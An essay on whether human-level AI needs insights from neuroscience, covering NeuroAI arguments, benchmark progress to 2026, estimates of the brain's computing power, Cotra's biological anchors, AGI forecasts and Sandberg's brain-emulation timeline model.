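In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers repeatedly waste effort by building human knowledge into their programs. The knowledge helps at first, but as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it eventually win. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. About 20 years later, search and self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

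Sutton added that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so engineers should build only methods for discovering this complexity. If he is right, engineers can avoid much of the complexity brake, because a training program can set billions of numbers without anyone understanding them.

However, some general methods drew on research on animals. Sutton lists convolution among the few ideas that modern computer vision still uses, and it came from research on cats' vision. His own best-known method, temporal-difference learning, came partly from research on animal learning. Search and self-play also work best where a program can easily practise millions of times, which is true of Go but not of driving.

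Language models aren't a pure example of the bitter lesson either. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) describes an industry in which lawyers, consultants and other specialists write examples and marking schemes for AI companies, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill. Their work brings human knowledge back into AI as training data, though very little of it is about the brain.

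### The case for NeuroAI

Hassabis and colleagues argued in 2017 that the number of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast and that very few of them work. They said engineers should look to the brain for clues because it is the only proof that a working design exists. They also thought engineers had good reason to keep working on an algorithm if it was found in the brain, even if it performed poorly at first.

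The argument is reasonable when engineers are stuck, but weaker when a method unlike the brain's already works. Doubts about whether brains use backpropagation would have been a poor reason to abandon it. The success of language models also suggests that designs capable of broad intellectual work are less rare than Hassabis and his colleagues feared.

Zador and 26 colleagues, including LeCun, made a more ambitious case. They argued that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and that abstract thought is a recent addition that depends on them. They therefore expected that building a machine with an animal's abilities would take much more work than going from there to human intelligence.

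They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a robotic or virtual animal must behave indistinguishably from a real one. An artificial beaver would build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel would jump through trees. Researchers would work up from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates, guided by the growing collections of neural and behavioural data.

Since then, AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. Language models became good at programming and mathematics while robots still struggled with housework. How long an ability took to evolve is apparently a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, especially when people have written down so much of their abstract reasoning. But Zador and his colleagues were right that skill with language doesn't automatically bring skill at handling objects.

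They also blamed the long delay between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and its use in AI on a shortage of researchers trained in both fields. Limited computing power explains the delay at least as well, since the network that won in 2012 needed graphics chips and more than a million labelled images.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs et al., 2026) argues that neuroscience could make AI more efficient and widen what it can do. But it describes the two fields as only loosely connected, despite significant recent progress in both. This is some evidence against the claim that AI needs a steady supply of discoveries about the brain.

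Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model's internal activity, as well as its behaviour, should match a brain's as closely as one individual's matches another's. This is a sensible standard for a model of the brain, but a machine could fail it and still do a person's job.

### Byrnes: copy the algorithm, ignore the mechanism

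Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the brain's learning algorithms are important to AI but most biological detail isn't. He begins *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* with a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit. The circuit used only 37 logic gates and relied on odd electrical effects, so it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes expects brains to be full of similar tricks that may never have a neat explanation.

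An engineer can reproduce what a neural circuit does without copying how the circuit does it. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying how the lobster's stomach circuit makes its rhythm, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes thinks the same applies to the neocortex, the large folded sheet that handles most complex thought. He sees it as a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict and act, so anything useful it does should have an explanation in those terms. On this view, the principles of human intelligence could be easier to understand than everything a worm's nervous system does.

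He makes an exception for instincts. An inborn reaction might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499, and no simple principle would explain it. In his later theory, which the Asterisk essay explains, the cortex and several other regions learn from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply mostly fixed instincts and rewards that direct the learning. As evidence, the essay cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if the brain's special-purpose machinery had evolved there, but it doesn't show what the machinery computes.

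The lobster example makes the task look easier than it is. A programmer can replace the stomach circuit because biologists know what it produces, but nobody can yet describe what the neocortex does precisely enough to program it. Byrnes called his confidence that researchers already vaguely understand the neocortex's algorithms a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". Still, his distinction answers much of the complexity argument. If he is right, engineers could learn what they need from the brain long before scientists understand most of it.

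### The record to late 2026

AI has advanced quickly on tests of reasoning, mathematics and long tasks. If the complexity brake held back AI researchers too, as Allen and Greaves expected, broad ability should have arrived slowly without a much better theory of cognition.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5 percent when the test appeared in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The result therefore depends heavily on the software around the model. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

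In mathematics, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, replaced the tier's original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. It had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

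The research group METR measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. That length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. This is at least a 270-fold increase in three years. A 50% success rate is still too low for a model to be easy to rely on, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

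These results show that broad intellectual ability did not have to wait for a detailed science of the brain. Companies keep some of their methods secret, so a recent discovery about the brain may have contributed to one of those. But the main published methods are transformers, backpropagation, scale, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The ideas in them that came from neuroscience are decades old and fall far short of the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

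These results don't show that AI can match people in every respect without further help from brain science. Yann LeCun doesn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*).

LeCun and Marcus each propose a remedy that does not depend on mapping a brain. LeCun wants machines that learn an internal model of the world and use it to plan. Marcus has argued since the 1990s that some kinds of reasoning require explicit symbols, like the variables in algebra. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues cited a neural network with a separate memory that had learned to find the shortest route through a subway map. Some researchers had thought only symbol processing could solve this kind of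 problem.

### Learning on the job

A person gets better at a job by doing it, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) calls deployed models "mostly static artifacts". These models can use new information in the text they are reading, or keep notes and consult them later. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compares this to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on tattoos and notes.

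Changing the weights after release is risky because new training can erase old skills. Neuroscientists have found that some synapses enlarged by learning stay enlarged while an animal learns other things. This helped to inspire a 2017 method called elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

penalty = λ Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of a weight after the old task, F_i measures how important that weight was, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. Moving a weight with an importance of 10 adds ten times the penalty of moving one with an importance of 1 by the same amount. The method helped on sequences of tasks, but nine years later the problem remains open, so borrowing an idea from synapses wasn't enough to solve it.

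Harrington, Saxena and colleagues write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing what the model reads. Byrnes thinks this leaves out something essential. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that training a model to imitate people doesn't give it their ability to keep learning, and that if developers wrote a separate program to keep updating the weights, that program would be doing the learning.

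Brain data are unlikely to supply the missing method soon. Biologists don't yet know the rules by which the brain makes lasting changes to itself, and engineers can test new rules much faster on artificial networks.

### Learning from little data

AI systems usually need far more experience than people do. The figures below for language and for a person's driving practice come from the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the rest come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

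| Skill | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Language | about 200 million tokens by adulthood | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Driving | about 20 hours of practice | about 10 billion supervised miles by Tesla's fleet |
| StarCraft II | less than a year of play to become competitive | about 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years of self-play |

A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens is given 50,000 times as much language as a person hears and reads while growing up. The LessWrong essay argues that such comparisons are unfair, because a teenager starts driving lessons after about 16 years of learning how the world works. It cites a 2018 experiment in which people finished a simple video game in less than two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters so that players couldn't recognise them, the game took more than 20 minutes. Much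 of the human advantage in that game came from knowledge the players already had.

But people also acquired most of that knowledge from limited data. Patel notes that the genome is far too small to hold the weights of a trained network. Sight and hearing provide a lot of extra data, but people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so that data can't be the main explanation.

The brain's size may be part of the answer, since larger networks need less data. A formula from 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, gives a language model's error as

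L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is an error that no model can remove. When developers divide a fixed computing budget between N and D as efficiently as possible, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would make the A term zero. It could then reach the same error with less text, by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the original estimates of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5, close to Patel's figure of 10. Size alone would therefore reduce a 50,000-fold gap only to about 6,000-fold, if the formula holds that far beyond the models used to fit it.

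Better algorithms can also reduce the gap. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of an Atari game, plans with it, and re-examines its old experiences. After about two hours of play per game, its average score was higher than the human baseline, although it did badly at some games that require long exploration. Its designers reduced the amount of play it needed by using more computing for each moment of play, and they didn't use brain recordings or wiring maps.

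Many jobs may not require a machine to learn as efficiently as a person. Companies can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses, so Patel expects models that learn inefficiently to be profitable at common tasks. These models would have more trouble with work that regularly presents new problems.

By Zador and colleagues' figures, training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, over 300 times the roughly 3.2 megawatt-hours that a 20-watt brain uses in 18 years. But the model's owner can copy it once it is trained, whereas every new person has to learn from the beginning.

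### Physical skill

A person can learn within hours to operate a robot arm or humanoid robot remotely, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. The robots' bodies are therefore good enough for much useful work, and the main problem is controlling them. Millions of hours of demonstrations haven't yet made AI reliable at complex, open-ended physical tasks.

Self-driving cars have made more progress. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had covered about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. The LessWrong essay suggests that small onboard computers explain much of the remaining difficulty. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion four-bit parameters. The essay estimates that a human brain has 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times that number.

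Byrnes objected in the comments that size isn't the main problem. He argued that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of varied virtual experience, videos and books. The essay's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas were still missing, but didn't expect them to look very different from current ones.

There is some evidence for LeCun's remedy, at least in virtual worlds. Dreamer 4, a system from 2025, learned a model of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside that model. It learned to collect diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without playing the real game during training. Earlier systems did worse with 100 times as much data. A kitchen is much harder to model than Minecraft, but this approach doesn't require data about the brain either.

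Neuroscience may be more useful for deciding what a machine should find rewarding. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Adam Marblestone argues that the brain's advantage comes from its reward functions rather than its architecture. Young animals find play and exploration rewarding long before the skills they gain are useful. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of their learning centre. A wiring map could help researchers work out what each kind contributes to learning.

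Engineers have found some useful rewards on their own. They gave a program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped it beat the standard human benchmark on every game in a set of 57 Atari games. Researchers could test whether rewards from biology work better by giving one simulated animal reward signals taken from a fly or mouse, giving another the best signals engineers have devised, and comparing how much experience each needs to learn the same skills.

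## Can the brain's computing power date human-level AI?

The human brain shows that a finite amount of computing is enough for human intelligence, provided that computers can do what the brain does. Some forecasters have therefore estimated the brain's computing power and used the date when machines would match it to predict when human-level AI would arrive. This method doesn't require anyone to map a brain or explain how it works. But a fast enough computer also needs the right software, and so far the date when hardware becomes fast enough has been a poor guide to when that software arrives.

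### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*). The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

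Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and had about a thirtieth of that power. In his 1998 paper, *When will computer hardware*, he finds it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of 1/30. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency. If it were 1/3,000, the same match would imply that the brain's power is about 10¹⁶.

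Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In the 1980s he estimated 10¹³ operations per second for the brain and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. By 2020, a $10,000 Nvidia V100 chip could perform up to 10¹⁴. However, his 1988 book projected human-level AI for around 2010, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). The fastest supercomputers had passed 10¹⁵ operations per second by then, but no AI was close to human level. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

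Ray Kurzweil counted synapses instead. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) quotes his 1999 calculation, which multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought only about 10¹³ operations per second, about 1/2,000 of what he expected. Gaming chips delivered more computation per dollar, but not 2,000 times more. He had also assumed far more activity than neurons can sustain. At one calculation per connection per second, his method gives 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's estimate. His date for human-level AI, 2029, could still prove right, but mostly for reasons other than his hardware forecast.

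### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for an Open Philanthropy report on how many operations per second would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing one has 100,000 bricks. That many must be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

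*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), his summary, gives these results:

| Method | What it uses | Result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals between the brain's cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | programs that imitate the retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | programs that classify images, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
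| Limit | the brain's energy supply | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | how fast the brain moves information | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method. Its main calculation is

synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many earlier estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second, but according to one study, even an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. When a spike arrives, a simple model adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations in case the details this model omits matter. The lowest values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. Using 170 trillion synapses, one spike per second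 and ten operations per spike gives 1.7 × 10¹⁵.

That is about 8,000 times less than the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for the five-compartment emulation, mainly because Carlsmith counted operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives.

He also allowed 100 to a million operations per second per neuron for determining whether it fires, which falls within the same range. He thought learning probably fitted too, though he was less sure. Neuromodulators and other signals might matter a great deal to how the brain works, but most are slower or less precise than spikes, so he didn't expect them to add much to the computing required.

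Carlsmith's range could be too low if individual neurons are very complicated. He noted that using Beniaguev's seven-layer network for every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Spieler and Rahaman's team later found a much smaller unit, with only about 8,000 parameters. If each parameter takes two operations every millisecond, 86 billion such units would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This is still above Carlsmith's range, but it is about a thousand times lower than the estimate based on Beniaguev's network.

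The other methods depend on even rougher assumptions. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started with an image classifier that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten pictures per second. He guessed that matching human vision would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain, though he called these guesses "very made-up". Dividing 10¹² by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

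The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If each operation erases one bit, a perfect computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. A digital computer might need more than this to match the brain, because the brain may not work through operations like these. The two communication estimates, neither of which Carlsmith had checked, came from comparing the brain's internal traffic with that of a V100 and of supercomputers.

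He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. The experts disagreed, and he warned that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith cited a network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore tried to forecast when someone could afford to train a system with human-like abilities.

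Cotra's target was "transformative AI", which Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. This usually means automating most scientific work, so it is close to human-level AI. She looked for processes in biology that resemble training and called them anchors. The table gives rough central values, though she used wide ranges.

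| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain computes by adulthood | 10²⁴ |
| Neural network, short tasks | a brain-sized network, one second per example | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, medium tasks | the same, one hour per example | 8 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long tasks | the same, one year per example | 7 × 10³⁵ |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per example | about 10³³ |
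| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ |

The neural network rows depend on how long a system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while running a research project might take a year. The calculation multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the length of each example in seconds and by the number of examples. It uses 22 trillion examples, a median that a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) attributes to Cotra's report. For one-hour examples, the total is 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP.

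Cotra divided 90 percent of her probability among the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low. This gave her a probability distribution over the amount of computation training would require with 2020 methods. To turn it into dates, she projected the three trends that Epoch AI lists: more efficient algorithms, cheaper computing and greater willingness to spend. For each year, she estimated the largest affordable training run and the probability that it would be big enough.

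Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her median moved to 2040 under aggressive assumptions and 2090 under conservative ones.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030, without changing her mind about the brain. Her main reason was that she had come to think a lower target, automating AI research, would be enough, since the resulting systems could then help to automate the rest of science. Programming also has quick feedback and plenty of examples, so a system might not need to train on long tasks. She also found that she had underestimated the computing a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

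### Comparing a lifetime with a training run

A billion seconds is about 32 years. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 32-year-old's brain has performed about 10¹⁵ × 10⁹, or 10²⁴, operations. Meta published the training figure for Llama 3.1. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training (FLOP) | Number of 32-year lifetimes |
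|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Developers have therefore passed the lifetime anchor by a wide margin. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime of brain computation takes 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the estimate for training Grok 4. Yet neither GPT-4 nor Grok 4 could do most people's jobs, so human-level AI did not arrive as soon as training used a lifetime's worth of computing.

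One explanation is that evolution had already done much of the brain's training, as a commenter on Cotra's update argued. The genome could hold a very good learning method, though it can't hold a trained network's weights.

A brain and a language model also use their computing differently. If the brain's 10²⁴ operations are divided among the roughly 200 million tokens a person encounters by adulthood, each token gets 5 × 10¹⁵. Llama 3.1 was trained on far more text, but with only about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token, or about 2,000 times fewer. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a brain also has to see, move and keep its body alive, but the two totals clearly don't measure the same kind of learning.

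### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that such differences make the anchors nearly useless for predicting dates. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to be informative, and he thought the same was true of computing. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make calculations based on current methods irrelevant, so he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

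Holden Karnofsky, who then worked with Cotra, replied in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He used the anchors to set rough limits on the date. If existing methods would work with enough computing power, the date when that much becomes affordable is a late estimate, because a better method could only make human-level AI arrive sooner. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, but the limit holds only if the anchor is high enough. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that even evolution, the obvious candidate for a safe upper limit, may be too low because the anchor counts only the animals' nervous systems. A simulated evolution would also have to compute the world they lived in, which could take far more computing power.

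Computing is also a better basis for a forecast than watts, because language models improve fairly predictably with more computing. A forecaster who knew how much computing human-level AI needed could say something about when it will arrive, but can't work out that amount from the brain. If Carlsmith's central figure is right and Grok 4 is not human-level, training human-level AI with the methods of 2025 would have taken more than 500 times the computing of a human lifetime. The true multiple could be a thousand or a billion, and it falls as algorithms improve.

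Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's largest error was about how fast algorithms would improve. She had evidence that the computing needed to match an older image classifier had halved every 16 months, but she expected slower progress on a harder problem and assumed about 30 percent a year. The actual figure was about 200 percent, so the computing needed for a given result fell by about two-thirds each year. Combined with the growth in computing itself, this multiplied "effective" computing by 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 she had expected.

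The error matters because the model required growth of about twelve factors of ten, which takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than this suggests because she expected the growth in spending to slow. Errors about the brain's computing power matter much less. At the faster rate, an error of a factor of ten moves the date by about one year, and Carlsmith's entire range covers about four years. According to the retrospective, removing every anchor except the one based on a human brain with tasks lasting hours to days barely changed the estimates.

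It concludes that Yudkowsky was partly wrong and partly right. The new approach he predicted hasn't appeared, and progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable. But he also argued that AI would come before the 2050s if current methods improved quickly or someone found a better one, and current methods have improved enough to make that timing look likely. Cotra's framework was more useful than he acknowledged, although it succeeded mostly because it tracked investment in computing.

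Still, the lifetime comparison means it is no longer plausible to argue that human-level AI must be far off because computers are much weaker than brains, unless the brain needs far more computing power than Carlsmith thought. If it needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, for example, a lifetime would take 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times as many as Grok 4's training.

### What forecasts rest on now

According to Astral Codex Ten, most current forecasts for AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Part of the spread comes from disagreement about what to forecast. A discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes two predictions by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2023 he thought a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years. He later predicted something much more demanding, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027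 and almost certainly by 2030.

Forecasts of human-level AI depend on how it is defined, even when the same people answer. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, although doing every task would seem to include doing every job. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and they answered before the fastest recent progress.

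Several newer forecasts extrapolate from what AI systems can do. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates when a system will succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person a month. If the length of the tasks that systems can do at that success rate doubles every 170 days, they will reach a month in about 2029. Redwood thinks AI research might then speed up substantially, but has little confidence in extrapolating that far, partly because growth in computing will probably slow.

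The AI Futures group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In its earlier model, the group used METR's measurements of task length to estimate how much computing an Automated Coder would need. The update adds evidence from how much AI speeds up work and how much revenue it earns. An Automated Coder could arrive well before a machine that can do nearly all human cognitive work.

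Most of these dates also assume that nobody deliberately stops or slows AI development. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that if regulation delayed progress by 20 years, forecasts without it would be missing one of the most important factors.

Forecasts that still use the brain's computing power now give similar dates. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures for spending and algorithms into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030. The 13-year change came from updated trends in computing and algorithms, not from new knowledge of the brain.

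## When might a human brain be emulated, and could AI bring it sooner?

Published estimates for the first human brain emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125, while most forecasts of human-level AI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. AI could greatly speed up work on emulation. But the AI that would help most could already do research at least as well as people can, so emulation would probably still come after human-level AI.

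### Sandberg's model

The most explicit forecast comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result comes up. Sandberg, who had co-written the 2008 roadmap, generated 100,000 scenarios this way. In each one, the model picks:

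- the level of detail an emulation needs, usually close to a model of the detailed electrical activity in each neuron, which determines how much computing it takes
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a curve for future computing power per dollar, which follows past data and eventually levels off
- the year, within three decades of 2014, when large-scale research on scanning begins
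- the time from then until scanning works, typically about 10 years
- the time from then until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model, which varies much more (the standard deviation is 30 years)

Hardware is ready in the first year when the budget buys enough computing. Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose research begins in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 25, and computers become powerful enough in 2049. Emulation then arrives in 2055, when the neuroscience is finished, and a faster scanner or computer would not bring it sooner. Scanning and neuroscience start at the same time, so a late start delays both.

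In 20 percent of the scenarios in Sandberg's model, computers never become powerful enough for emulation. Of the remaining scenarios, a quarter reach emulation before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 percent do so before 2040. The model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. This figure assumes that a computer can reproduce what the brain does and that scientists can learn to interpret the scans. Sandberg didn't estimate the chance that these assumptions are false.

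Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Early dates occur when a crude model of the brain is good enough, when a project is fast or well funded, or when computing happens to grow quickly. Late dates are more common when emulation needs a lot of computing power.

The result is sensitive to the data on computing. With an older dataset, computers never became powerful enough in 51 percent of scenarios. The median for the remaining scenarios was earlier, at 2059, but the overall chance of emulation by then was only about 25 percent. When Sandberg used a simple exponential curve, which followed the slower long-run growth of computing, the median was later, at 2115.

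Hardware now looks like a smaller obstacle. The 2008 roadmap's estimate of the computing power needed to simulate detailed electrical activity was roughly 700 times the 2025 estimate for five-compartment neurons. The central 2026 estimate of the running cost is about $350 million a year, which is within Sandberg's range of budgets. If that estimate is right, scanning and neuroscience will determine the date. Sandberg called neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, and warned that his model was in many ways just a combination of his guesses.

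In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) described four scenarios instead of calculating a distribution of dates. They also required a simulated body and environment, which Sandberg's model doesn't date separately. Their largest uncertainties were whether engineers could make tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They thought the most likely scenario was that people would achieve emulation and use it for moderately cooperative ends. This is not necessarily more optimistic than Sandberg's 40 percent, because the most likely of four scenarios can still have a probability below half.

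### What neuroscientists expect

In *Everything and more*, the philosopher Mandelbaum (2022) warned that optimism about emulation may be misplaced. He thought the optimism understandable, given the popularity of computational theories of mind and the funding for connectomics. One way to test this optimism is to ask neuroscientists how much of a mind they would expect to find in a preserved brain.

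Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They recruited 33 from researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 from the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

Most of them (70.5 percent) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular details. Fewer (45.6 percent) agreed that it would be possible in principle to read out at least one specific memory from a perfect static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1 percent disagreed. These views are compatible, because a memory could be stored in synapses and still be unreadable without measuring the neurons' activity. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 percent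 chose measurements of changing neural activity.

The survey also asked whether an emulation that reproduces an animal's long-term memory behaviour is possible in theory. The median probability was 40 percent if researchers had a perfect structural map of the animal but recordings only from other members of its species, and 62 percent if they had also recorded the animal itself. A human emulation would probably have to rely on the first method, since nobody can record most of a living person's neurons.

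Respondents disagreed a lot, which these medians don't show. On the easier question of whether a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked respondents by what year they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The median answers for a human were 2075, 2125 and 2200. Respondents had to choose from a list that went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so "2125" could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

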